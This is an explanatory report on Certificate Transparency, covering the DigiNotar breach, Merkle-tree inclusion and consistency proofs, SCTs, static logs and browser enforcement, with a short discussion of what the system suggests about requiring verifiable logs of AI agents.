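# Certificate Transparency and what it teaches about requiring verifiable logs of AI agents

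## Web certificates, the 2011 failure and the idea of public logs

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Google engineers designed it after an intruder broke into a Dutch company in 2011 and made false certificates for Google, Facebook and dozens of other names. Anyone can read the logs and check that the organisations running them have not altered them. Chrome, Safari and other browsers now reject certificates that come without proof of logging. The system is a rare example of an industry-wide requirement to keep verifiable records, which makes it a natural example to study for anyone who wants AI agents to leave such records too.

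### What a certificate vouches for

When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it encrypts the traffic. Encryption is of little use if the machine at the other end belongs to an impostor, so the browser first uses a certificate to get some assurance that it has reached the owner of the domain (the site's name, such as example.com). A certificate is a small signed file that ties a domain to a public key, one half of a pair of cryptographic keys. The site's owner keeps the other half secret, and an impostor cannot use the certificate without it.

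The signature comes from a certificate authority, or CA, an organisation that checks who controls a domain and signs a certificate to that effect. The check can be quite simple. In an example from the project's website, Certificate Transparency, the authority asks the applicant to put a random value into the domain's DNS record, the public entry that directs traffic to the site. Someone who can do that presumably controls the domain. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, reports that one nonprofit authority, Let's Encrypt, serves more than 700 million websites and issues ten million certificates on some days.

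Each browser or operating system carries a list of the authorities it trusts, called its root store. To check a certificate, the browser verifies the signature on it, then the signature on the signer's own certificate, and so on up the chain until it reaches an authority in the store. If the chain doesn't lead to one, the user sees a warning. Software makers' lists differ. In 2025 Microsoft's store included a Croatian authority, Fina CA, that Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android left out of theirs, according to *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

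The standard check does not tie a domain to a particular authority. Even if a bank buys all its certificates from one careful firm, a browser will still accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other authority in the root store. Ben Laurie's *acmqueue* article *Certificate Transparency* put the number of trusted authorities at several hundred. The safety of every site therefore depends on the weakest of them, and the site's owner has no say in which authorities browsers trust.

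Misissuance occurs when a certificate authority signs a certificate that breaks the rules, especially one that the domain's owner did not authorise. It can happen at an honest authority if an outsider tricks it or an employee goes rogue. The term also covers more routine faults, such as outdated cryptography or too long a lifetime, which harm nobody directly but suggest that the authority is careless.

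### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written by investigators at the security firm Fox-IT, is the fullest account of its collapse. It traces the intruder from DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011 to the network segment that held its signing servers on 1 July. The first rogue certificates followed on 10 July. The investigators eventually identified 531 and warned that there might be more. An interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), lists the names on them, including Google, Facebook, Twitter, Skype, the CIA, Mossad and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing.

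DigiNotar noticed the rogue certificates after nine days. A routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's back-office records had stopped working, and when the test ran again on 19 July, it showed a mismatch. Staff revoked the rogue certificates they could find, in batches, and by the end of the month believed they had contained the damage, but they did not tell the browser makers. In *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that DigiNotar had stayed silent for six weeks, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site.

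Staff had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain, and DigiNotar's systems held no record of its serial number. Browsers could query a DigiNotar server to check whether a certificate was still valid, but the server returned "good" for serial numbers missing from its records, as the standard then prescribed. From 4 August, someone used the certificate on a mass scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The attack also required the victims' traffic to reach the impostor, and the investigators thought it most likely that the attacker had planted false addresses in the DNS servers that Iranian users relied on.

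The attack came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was blocking the site. Chrome blocked it only because Google had built in a list of acceptable certificates for its own domains, a check known as pinning. In the overview *Certificate Transparency*, an engineer who worked on the system for Chrome calls the episode a close call and wonders whether anyone would have learned of the attack without that post. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder had created it and 25 days after its mass use began.

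By then DigiNotar's server had received queries about the certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat this as a very rough guide to the number of people affected, because several users can share an address and some older browsers never made the query. Those affected may have lost more than one day's mail, since an attacker with a stolen login cookie could open the whole mailbox and use it to reset the victim's passwords on other services.

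The rogue certificates came to public attention 49 days after the first was issued, and only by luck. That is the baseline for judging any later detection scheme. DigiNotar knew for 40 of those days that it had suffered a serious breach, though, so part of the delay was concealment, which a better alarm inside the company would not have prevented.

DigiNotar kept its logs on the signing servers, where the intruder had full administrative rights, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still serve as clues, but their absence could not rule out further false certificates. Because nobody could say how many false certificates existed, Mozilla decided that blocking the known ones was not enough and made Firefox stop trusting DigiNotar altogether. Other browser makers did the same. On 20 September a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt.

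### Publishing in place of preventing

One possible response to DigiNotar was to make false certificates impossible to use. Laurie assessed several such proposals against the constraints of a working browser. A new scheme had to spread gradually, since the whole web could not switch in a single day. It had to be open to every site, and it could not slow down page loads, add another party that everyone had to trust, or ask users to understand warnings they already ignored.

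Pinning is unsuitable for every site to use, because if an owner loses the key, the site stays unreachable until the pin expires. Notary services, which tell a browser whether others have seen a certificate before, raise a false alarm whenever a site renews. Signed DNS records shift trust to domain registries and registrars, whose security record Laurie judged worse than that of the certificate authorities. Laurie was arguing for Google's own design, so his comparison is hardly neutral. Later experience supports him on pinning, at least. The Chrome engineer's essay describes it as dying out and as a hazard to the sites that used it.

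Google's engineers settled on publishing every certificate in public logs. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification also known as RFC 6962, states that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". An authority can still sign a false certificate, and a browser will still accept it if it comes with proof of logging. But the owner of the domain can now find the false certificate in the logs, demand its revocation and report the authority.

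Separate organisations run the logs, and the browser checks for signed evidence from them. Having each authority publish its own list would have been simpler, but a compromised or dishonest authority would leave out the certificate that mattered. DigiNotar's records, for example, had no entry for the Google certificate. Laurie and colleagues wrote that browsers should eventually refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates". The design does not rely on trusting the log operators, because a structure of cryptographic hashes lets outsiders detect an operator that removes or alters an entry.

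If the scheme had been in full force in July 2011, browsers would have rejected the Google certificate unless the intruder had submitted it to the logs, which would have made it public. A log operator usually has 24 hours to publish a certificate it has accepted, so Google could have seen this one on about 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass attack began, without DigiNotar's cooperation. This assumes that the log operator was honest and that somebody at Google was reading the log. According to the specification, proof of logging does not show that a certificate is genuine, since the domain's owner may never have looked, or the authority may have refused to revoke it.

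Google launched the first log in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, and the specification was published in June, labelled "experimental". RFC 9162 has since formally replaced it, but Chrome still refers to the 2013 text when describing the system. Chrome requires logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

### Who has power over whom

An article in ACM Queue on the market for encrypted websites lists four main parties: site owners, certificate authorities, browsers and users. Certificate Transparency adds the log operator and the monitor, a person or service that searches the logs for suspicious entries. Users don't have to do anything, so the work falls to the other five parties.

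| Party | Task | Hold over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Checks who controls a domain, signs the certificate, usually submits it to the logs | Can sign for any domain; can revoke a certificate or decline to |
| Log operator | Runs a public log and returns signed evidence of submission | Can withhold or hide an entry, at the risk that outsiders prove it |
| Browser (in practice, its maker) | Keeps the root store; checks each certificate for evidence of logging | Can drop an authority, drop a log, or refuse a certificate |
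| Monitor | Reads the logs and alerts domain owners | Can only publicise what it finds |
| Domain owner | Requests certificates; knows which ones it asked for | Can complain to the authority or the browser maker |

Only a domain's owner can say for certain whether a certificate in its name is genuine, but the owner has to ask the authority to revoke a false one. Even then, browsers differ in whether and how they learn of the revocation, according to a footnote in the Chrome engineer's essay. The browser maker can put an authority out of business, but it usually doesn't know which certificates a given company ordered. The logs carry information from the domain owner to the browser maker.

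No statute gives browser makers their power over certificate authorities. A reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement objected that the company was acting as judge, jury and executioner and harming innocent DigiNotar customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in the root store and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser. His description is probably right. A certificate authority depends on the browser far more than the browser depends on any one authority, so the browser maker can set terms without legislation.

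Browser makers can still cause serious disruption when they stop trusting a certificate authority. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued under the state's own programme, but it withdrew the exemption within days, after a government audit invalidated the assurance behind it. When trust in those certificates ended, Laurie notes, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. A browser maker deciding whether to drop a larger authority has to consider much wider disruption.

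### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and take actions to carry out a task. It may search files, run code, send messages or place orders through software tools, and it uses the results to choose its next step. An agent log records what the agent was told, which tools it called and what they returned. If the company running the agent keeps the only copy on machines that the agent or an intruder can reach, a clean log is no evidence that nothing happened, as with DigiNotar's logs.

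The same logging technique is already used for software releases and AI models, according to *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build such systems. The guide warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs", so somebody able to judge the entries has to read them promptly. The domain's owner can do this for a certificate, but it is much less obvious who could read an agent's tool calls and know which should not have happened.

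A certificate is a short, self-contained public document that has no use until a browser accepts it. An agent's activity is long and often private, and much of it takes effect without passing a check like the browser's. For a requirement to keep verifiable agent logs to hold up as the certificate requirement has, someone must be able to make a faithful record of an agent's behaviour that outsiders can check. Some party must also be able and willing to reject agents without such a record, as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

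## Building a log that outsiders can check

To rely on a log without trusting its operator, outsiders need to know that a particular certificate is in it and that nobody has changed or removed older entries. They could check both by downloading the whole log and comparing it with an earlier copy, but many logs hold more than two billion certificates (Ristić, 2025, *Waiting for Static CT Logs*). Certificate Transparency instead arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, so each check takes only about a kilobyte of data.

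### Finding one entry among eight

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The logs use SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. Even a tiny change to the input gives an entirely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Suppose a log has eight entries, d0 to d7. The operator hashes each entry separately to get the leaf hashes A to H, then joins them in pairs and hashes each pair. AB, for example, is the hash of A followed by B. Another round gives ABCD and EFGH, and hashing those two together gives a single top hash. The result is a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle:

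```
                  top hash
               /            \
          ABCD                EFGH
         /    \              /    \
       AB      CD          EF      GH
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D      E    F  G    H
     |    |  |    |      |    |  |    |
     d0   d1 d2   d3     d4   d5 d6   d7
```

If someone alters d5, F changes, and so do EF, EFGH and the top hash. The 32-byte top hash therefore commits the operator to the content and order of all eight entries.

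Now suppose a reader has d5 and the top hash and wants to confirm that d5 is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which in this case consists of the three hashes E, GH and ABCD. The reader does the rest:

1. Hash d5 to get F.
2. Hash E and F together to get EF.
3. Hash EF and GH together to get EFGH.
4. Hash ABCD and EFGH together, and compare the result with the top hash.

If the two top hashes match, d5 is in the tree. An operator who had left d5 out would have to break SHA-256 to find three hashes that produced the same top hash. The reader can do this check without seeing the other seven entries.

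In the specification, Laurie and colleagues put a byte with the value zero in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value one in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an operator could present the joined hashes E and F as an entry, so two different lists of entries could have the same top hash.

Doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and one for a log of 2,147,483,648 (2^31) entries needs 31. At 32 bytes per hash, the larger proof is 992 bytes. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* lists 1,537,260,727 entries for a real log, whose proofs also need up to 31 hashes.

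### Showing that the log only grew

An inclusion proof is only as reliable as the top hash it leads to. The operator therefore publishes a signed statement, called a tree head, that gives the top hash, the number of entries and the time. As the log grows, the operator issues new tree heads, and a reader who has kept an old one can use it to test whether the new tree still contains everything in the old tree.

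Suppose the reader saved the tree head when the log had four entries and the top hash was ABCD. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends a consistency proof, which here is the single hash EFGH. The reader hashes the saved ABCD together with EFGH and compares the result with the new top hash. If the operator had rewritten d2 since then, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to ABCD and the comparison would fail.

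That proof is short because the first four entries fill half of the new tree. Going from six entries to eight takes three hashes: ABCD, EF and GH. The reader combines ABCD and EF to reproduce the old top hash, then uses all three to reproduce the new one. Since ABCD and EF go into both calculations, the first six entries must be the same in both trees. A consistency proof for a log of 2.1 billion entries needs at most 32 hashes.

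All of this depends on somebody keeping old tree heads. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, an introduction to the technique, warns that an operator could otherwise alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree undetected. Because the operator signs each tree head, anyone holding two contradictory ones from the same log can prove that the operator misbehaved. But an operator could still show different trees to different readers (a split view) until the readers compared their tree heads or independent witnesses began countersigning them.

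### From precertificate to browser

Most website software can't send evidence of logging separately, so the certificate usually includes it. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to designing such systems, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because the authority can get the evidence only after logging the certificate, but adding the evidence changes the certificate.

The authority solves this with a precertificate. After checking that the applicant controls the domain, it draws up the certificate it intends to issue, adds a marker that makes browsers reject it, and signs it. Under the specification, this signature is binding, so wrongly signing a precertificate counts as misissuance even if no final certificate follows.

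Next, the authority sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that links it to a root. Each log's software confirms that the chain leads to an authority on the log's list. This check stops people from flooding the log with junk and preserves evidence of who was responsible for a bad certificate. The log operator does not check who controls the domain.

Each log then returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT, which contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature covering the time and the certificate's contents. The authority removes the marker, inserts the SCTs, signs the final certificate and gives it to the site owner. If too few logs respond, the authority can't issue a certificate that browsers will accept. Ristić describes this dependence as "terrifying", although it had not caused a global outage by September 2025.

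When someone visits the site, the browser receives the final certificate with the SCTs inside. It removes the SCTs to reconstruct what each log signed, then checks the signatures against a list of recognised logs and their public keys. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for one that lasts longer, from logs run by at least two operators. The browser doesn't contact any log during the visit, so a slow or broken log can't delay the page.

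### A promise with a deadline

An SCT is a promise to include a certificate in the log, so it does not prove that the certificate is there. In the original design, the log signs and returns the SCT immediately, before adding the certificate to the tree. The operator then has a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay and usually 24 hours, to add it. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the delay was meant to avoid slowing certificate issuance.

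The operator's signature is valid whether or not the operator keeps its promise to log the certificate, so the browser can't tell if the promise was broken. The certificate could be missing from the log because the operator's system lost it after signing or because the operator was working with an attacker, and browsers would still accept it.

Somebody therefore has to check that the operator kept the promise. Once the deadline has passed, anyone with the certificate can ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the operator can't provide one, the SCT is signed evidence of the failure. A browser that made such requests for every site would reveal its user's browsing history to the log operators, so Laurie and colleagues suggest going through a trusted auditor or asking about a batch of certificates at once. Google also tests the logs centrally. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes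 a monitor that checks inclusion and consistency in near real time, with engineers on a rota who aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

Even when a log's operator is honest, someone could use a false certificate for up to a day before it became public, which might be enough for a short attack on a few people. The delay is usually much shorter, since operators typically add new entries every few seconds, according to Cloudflare (2025), which runs logs itself. The full 24 hours matters mainly when a log falls behind or its operator stalls on purpose.

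Newer logs have nearly eliminated the delay. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* (Valsorda, 2024) announced log software that gathers submissions for a second, adds them to the tree, and only then returns the SCTs. The certificate authority waits about 0.7 seconds on average. The SCT also records the entry's position in the log, so an auditor can find the entry without asking the operator to search for it. A sample issued in July 2026, shown in Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, encodes the position 346,277,125.

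Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the maximum merge delay for the newer type of log to one minute. One log engineer asked why the limit wasn't zero, since a log must know an entry's position before it can sign the SCT. DeBlasio (2025) replied for the Chrome team, in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, that an operator could assign a position before including the entry, and that a new entry may take a moment to spread through caches.

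But the browser still receives only a signature, and a dishonest operator can sign an SCT with a false position. Valsorda describes the position number as a step towards browsers verifying inclusion proofs themselves. A newer format, Merkle Tree Certificates, has the same aim.

Chrome now accepts SCTs from both types of log, so an attacker can still choose the older logs, which have a whole day to publish. In April 2026 most large authorities mainly used the older type. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, Valsorda (2026) found that Let's Encrypt began to prefer the newer logs on 27 March, while the others mostly relied on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. An engineer at Sectigo said in the same discussion that Apple still required at least one SCT from an older log.

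### Serving the log as files

Cost was the other reason for the redesign. In the older design, a reader asks the log's server for a proof or a range of entries, and the server assembles the answer from a database. Requests for proofs differ from one certificate to the next, so storing earlier answers saves the operator little work. Aas reports that each of Let's Encrypt's databases, covering certificates that expire within a given six months, held 7 to 10 terabytes, and that Let's Encrypt spent nearly seven figures a year on cloud services for its logs. Readers trying to download a whole log sometimes overloaded the database. Limiting their download speed protected it but meant they would find false certificates later.

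In the newer format, known as static or tiled, the operator publishes the log as small files called tiles. A full tile holds 256 entries or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. It never changes, so the operator can put it in cheap storage and let ordinary web caches distribute copies. Readers work out which tiles contain the hashes they need and assemble the proof themselves. For a full tree of 2.1 billion entries, a reader downloads four tiles, about 28 KB in all, to extract a 992-byte inclusion proof. This moves work from the operator to readers. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* points out that the hashing and the proofs are the same as in the older format.

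Let's Encrypt tested the format for a year on three logs. It submitted all of its own certificates, which make up most of those that browsers trust. McPherrin (2025) reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a single server comfortably handled the submissions to each log. Valsorda estimated that running a log of this type would cost about $10,000 a year. That figure is not directly comparable with what Let's Encrypt paid for its old logs. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's production logs to cost more than Valsorda's, though still far less than the old ones. Let's Encrypt has since stopped running logs of the older type.

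MerkleMap, a company that keeps a database of logged certificates, disputes the case against the older design in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It says that a static log offers no way to look up a certificate by its hash, and that its own database holds more than 18 billion certificates at a cost nowhere near seven figures. The missing lookup is less of a problem for anyone checking an SCT, since the SCT now gives the entry's position. The cost comparison is a stronger objection because it suggests that part of Let's Encrypt's bill came from how it had built its logs rather than the design itself.

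Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the original specification and generally liked the new design, raised another objection. Replying to Valsorda's announcement, he warned that relying on one server for submissions would make individual logs less dependable. Valsorda conceded that such a log might be unavailable more often, but argued that authorities could use other logs as long as there were enough of them. Lower costs should help increase the number of logs. Cloudflare counted only six organisations running logs in April 2025, and attributed the low number to the difficulty of operating them.

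### What the proofs leave open

None of this mathematics proves that an entry is true. DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have passed an inclusion check. Some kinds of entries are easier to verify than others. transparency.dev contrasts certificate logs with a log for the programming language Go, which records a hash for each version of each software package. Anyone can read that log and confirm that no version has two different hashes. Anyone can also test an entry in one firmware log by rebuilding the program from its published source code and comparing the result. The public has no such test for certificates. Log designers can choose claims that outsiders can test, but only if the subject matter allows it.

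The proofs also don't show that the log is complete, because a certificate that nobody submitted isn't in the tree. Hashing can't replace the pressure that browsers put on authorities to submit every certificate. Hash-chained records of an AI agent's actions have the same weakness, since they can expose a later change to an entry but not an action that nobody recorded.

The tree lets an operator prove that a given entry is in the log, but not that a list of search results is complete. A domain owner who relies on the operator's search page could therefore miss a false certificate that the operator had left out of the results. To be sure of catching it, someone has to download and check every entry.

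The proofs also don't show that anyone has checked the log. In August 2025, *The names tiles Static CT API extension* (Valsorda, 2025) described two new programs for reading logs. Neither verified the signature on the tree head or checked that the entries it downloaded belonged to the tree. Their makers apparently just wanted lists of domain names, and Valsorda guessed that programs like these might account for most of the logs' read traffic. A busy log may therefore have very few readers who would notice a problem.

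## Making unlogged certificates fail in browsers

A public log is of little use if authorities don't submit their certificates to it, and at first few did. When the specification came out in 2013, the logs held mainly certificates from Google and the authority GoDaddy, according to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018), a measurement study. The study lists privacy, business protection and security among the reasons for not submitting certificates. The other authorities began submitting theirs because browser makers, led by Google, gradually stopped accepting certificates without proof of logging.

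| From | Who enforces it | Certificates covered | Consequence of missing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Chrome | Extended Validation certificates | The owner's name disappears from the address bar, but the page loads |
| June 2016 | Chrome | New certificates from Symantec's roots | Chrome rejects the certificate |
| July 2018 | Chrome 68 | All public certificates issued after 30 April 2018 | Full-page warning |
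| Late 2018 | Apple | All public certificates issued after 15 October 2018 | The connection fails |
| February 2025 | Firefox 135 on desktop | Certificates from authorities in Mozilla's root store | The connection fails |
| Late 2025 | Firefox 145 on Android | The same | The same |
| 15 June 2026 | Chrome's root store policy | Precertificates from every authority in the store | The authority has broken the policy and may lose its place |

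### A lost label, then a blocked page

Google began with Extended Validation (EV) certificates, for which the authority also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. Chrome displayed the organisation's name beside the address. From January 2015 it left the name out if the certificate lacked proof of logging, but visitors could still use the site. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of how this and the later steps went. Six of its eight authors worked at Google, and it draws on usage data from Chrome.

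Google had announced the EV rule in September 2013, but most authorities waited until the last month before the deadline to start putting SCTs in their EV certificates. Chrome came with a list of existing certificates that were already in the logs but carried no SCTs, and it kept displaying their owners' names. The list preserved the name on more than 70% of EV connections at first and about 7% a year later. Google removed the list in June 2017. The share of EV connections that lost the name never exceeded 4%.

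The penalty was too mild to matter to some authorities. Between January 2015 and July 2018, Verizon's Cybertrust business issued 8,550 of its 8,556 EV certificates without SCTs, and the Swiss authority SwissSign issued 1,719 of its 1,908 without them. Site owners could still send SCTs from their own web servers, but the software for doing so was experimental.

After Symantec, a large certificate authority, misissued certificates, Chrome required logging for every certificate that Symantec's roots issued from 1 June 2016 and rejected any that failed to comply. When the check reached ordinary users that September, several popular sites stopped working. Symantec had let customers strip full domain names from what it sent to the logs. The option was for private internal domains, but some large public sites had selected it by accident, and Chrome did not accept the resulting SCTs.

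Missing or faulty proof of logging accounted for 1.2% of certificate errors in Chrome in the week ending 9 September 2016 and 0.3% five weeks later. Stark and colleagues point out that the damage would have been much larger if Google had started by requiring logging from several certificate authorities at once.

### A general rule, six months late

On 24 October 2016 Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team announced that the requirement would extend to every public certificate issued in October 2017 or later. In *Announcement*, Sleevi (2016) argued that the system was mature enough for this step and that logging had already changed how browser makers and site owners could detect and respond to misissuance. Anyone with a use case that the design did not serve had three months to bring it to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards.

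Authorities wanted to know what would happen to unlogged certificates. Doug Beattie of the authority GlobalSign said that losing the EV display was "a relatively small penalty for some customers", while rejection was much more severe. Bruce Morton of Entrust, another authority, asked whether Google would still allow unlogged certificates at all. Sleevi said it would, but that Chrome would not trust them by default. A company that wanted to keep its server names private could run its own private authority or configure Chrome on its own devices to skip the check.

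Beattie also proposed a compromise. An authority can restrict an intermediate certificate, which signs other certificates, to particular domains. He suggested publishing only the intermediate, so that outsiders would know the domain but not the individual server names. Sleevi rejected this. Chromium refuses all such schemes because, according to its documentation, if an honest company can hide part of a certificate, so can an attacker or an untrustworthy authority. The nearest thing to an exception is a wildcard certificate, which must still be logged but covers all the servers directly under a name such as internal.example.com without listing them.

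In April 2017 the Chrome team postponed the deadline to April 2018. It had held a two-day conference in February for 55 people, including log operators, certificate authorities, other browser makers and staff working on the US government's certificates. The team said the delay was mainly to support other browsers, whose makers were working out what they wanted from logging. It also wanted more robust logs, more time for web server developers, and better controls for companies that manage their own certificates.

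The extra months gave authorities time to find faults. In February 2018, O'Brien sent every known authority a notice of the rule and a survey on its progress (*Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, 2018). Beattie replied that GlobalSign had just discovered invalid SCTs in some of its certificates. Its software sometimes listed the domain names or other fields in a different order in the final certificate than in the precertificate, so the logs' signatures no longer matched. GlobalSign could fix this before the deadline. A few months later, those certificates would have produced warnings. Beattie wondered which other authorities had the same problem without knowing it.

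Chrome 68 began displaying the warnings in late July 2018. Users who visited a site with an unlogged certificate issued after 30 April saw a full-page error. If a page on another site used a script or image from such a site, that file silently failed to load.

Certificates issued before May 2018 were exempt until they expired. Stark and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the issue date weakened security somewhat, because the certificate authority writes that date itself and could backdate a certificate to avoid the rule. But a list of exempt certificates, like the one used for EV certificates, would have been far too long. The exemption also ended by itself. MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers, reports that since June 2021 most valid public certificates in active use have carried embedded SCTs.

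### Apple and Mozilla follow

Apple adopted the same approach within months. Spann and Basile (2018) told certificate authorities in *Apple Program Updates* that Apple's software would require logging for certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Each certificate would need two to five embedded SCTs, depending on its lifetime.

Mozilla took far longer. Stark and colleagues reported that Firefox had an experimental version of the check, but that an unexplained slowdown had held it up for over a year. Some Firefox developers doubted that the security benefit justified the work. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced the change on 4 February 2025, almost seven years after Chrome's deadline. By then the risk was small, and site owners had nothing to do, since any site that worked in Chrome and Safari should also work in Firefox. Mozilla's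 *Enforce Certificate Transparency in release on desktop* records that an earlier experiment had indicated no problems.

A former colleague of Keeler's had called the design complicated for the fairly weak security it delivers in practice. Keeler did not really dispute this when asked about it, but said that a browser can ignore the Merkle tree and treat SCTs as extra signatures on the certificate, and that the logs are still useful.

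Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox for Android has had the check since version 145. An unconfirmed bug report, Mozilla's *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, describes that version loading a test site that supplied no SCTs. A test site like this is an easy way to find out whether an announced check works.

### What users saw

Stark and colleagues studied whether the rules had disrupted ordinary web browsing. They used anonymous usage statistics from Chrome, more detailed error reports from users who had agreed to send them, scans by Google's web crawler, 36 certificate logs, and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

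In the week ending 1 February 2018, three months before the general rule took effect, 63.2% of encrypted connections already met Chrome's logging policy. Very few site owners had actively chosen to comply. Among compliant sites in a list of the 10,000 most popular, 42.4% used certificates that Cloudflare had obtained for its customers, all of which it logged. Another 26.8% had certificates from Symantec, 13.4% had EV certificates, and 10.3% had certificates from GlobalSign, which had started embedding SCTs in all its certificates to prepare for the deadline. These groups overlap a little but together account for most of the early adoption.

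The general rule caused a small but visible amount of trouble. In the week ending 2 September 2018, it and the earlier rules covered 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied, so about 0.2% of all encrypted connections failed to comply. Logging problems made up 3.4% of the certificate errors that users saw when opening a page, up from 0.02% in February. That share was smaller than the 9.4% of certificate errors caused by an earlier change, in the two months after Chrome began rejecting certificates that used the outdated hash function SHA-1.

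The detailed error reports listed 119 affected sites in a week in early summer and 9,649 in the September week. Stark and colleagues examined the ten sites that caused the most errors in each week. In the earlier week, Symantec's name-stripping option caused the errors at eight of them. In September, none of the ten had SCTs, because their authorities had not implemented logging, and eight of the ten were government sites. Chromium's documentation likewise describes government-run authorities as the most common laggards.

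Users clicked through 49.0% of the logging errors that Chrome 68 displayed, compared with 28.2% of all certificate errors that could be bypassed. In the forum threads, people disabled their antivirus software, reset their settings or switched browsers, and 19% of the threads mentioned that the affected sites worked in another browser. Many of the threads dated from the autumn of 2016, when a bug made outdated copies of Chrome reject sites whose certificates were properly logged.

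A browser's refusal is therefore a weaker barrier for individual users than it sounds. Someone lured to an impostor's site might well click through the warning, unless the real site uses a setting that removes that option. But these click-through rates come mostly from genuine sites with faulty certificates, where continuing did no harm, so they are a poor guide to how users behave in an attack. The warning also puts pressure on certificate authorities, because a bank or ministry whose visitors see a full-page error complains to the authority that issued its certificate. The authority then has a reason to fix the problem even if half the visitors clicked through.

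More recent surveys find almost complete compliance. Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024), in *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?*, collected certificates from about 4 million domains and found that authorities had submitted every valid one to between two and four logs. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, crawled a list of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026. Of these, 819,002 responded. The crawler saw 658,294 certificates, and 657,853 of them (99.9%) had embedded SCTs as proof of logging. Both surveys covered public websites, which have to work in browsers, so they don't measure how many unlogged certificates exist on private systems.

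### Useless, but not forbidden

Chrome's 2018 rule did not require authorities to log certificates. They could issue unlogged ones without breaking any rule, but browsers would reject them. Some customers wanted unlogged certificates, and DigiCert (2026), one of the larger authorities, let them opt out of logging to keep domain names secret for branding, privacy or network security.

In December 2025, a series of mistakes showed the drawback of this arrangement. Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), he traces most of the trouble to a routine changeover. Log operators open new logs every six months, and Apple and Google each publish a list of the logs that authorities should use. Google had set a waiting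 period of 70 days instead of 30 for two new logs, and two of DigiCert's were missing from Apple's list. Other logs were ready in time, but the 16 authorities had not checked both lists. Two of them also copied part of the SCT incorrectly, which invalidated the log's signature.

More than a week after Ayer's first public warning, only five of the 16 had fixed their systems. An authority that breaks a root store's policy normally has to publish an incident report, answer questions from the public and tell its auditor. None of that applied to a certificate that merely didn't work, so Ayer expected never to learn what had gone wrong. Ayer (2025) raised the matter on Mozilla's mailing list in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, and Jeremy Rowley asked whether it was a problem, since no browser's policy seemed to require logging. Rob Stradling agreed that neither the root store policies nor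 the industry's common rules, the Baseline Requirements, required SCTs. He added that the Baseline Requirements do specify how to encode any SCTs a certificate contains, so the copying mistakes were violations.

When browsers reject a faulty certificate, they penalize the fault immediately and without an investigation, but they don't make anyone explain it. The rejection also hurts the certificate authority's customer first. One reader told Ayer that a relative's business website produced warnings in Safari because of its GoDaddy certificate, and that the relative couldn't find anyone at GoDaddy who could help.

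Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) later added a requirement that, from 15 June 2026, every authority in Chrome's root store log each precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the corresponding certificate. The policy recommends, but does not require, logging the final certificate within 24 hours. DigiCert overstated the policy by telling its customers that both were compulsory, and on 1 June it stopped letting them opt out of logging. Customers who want secrecy must now use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

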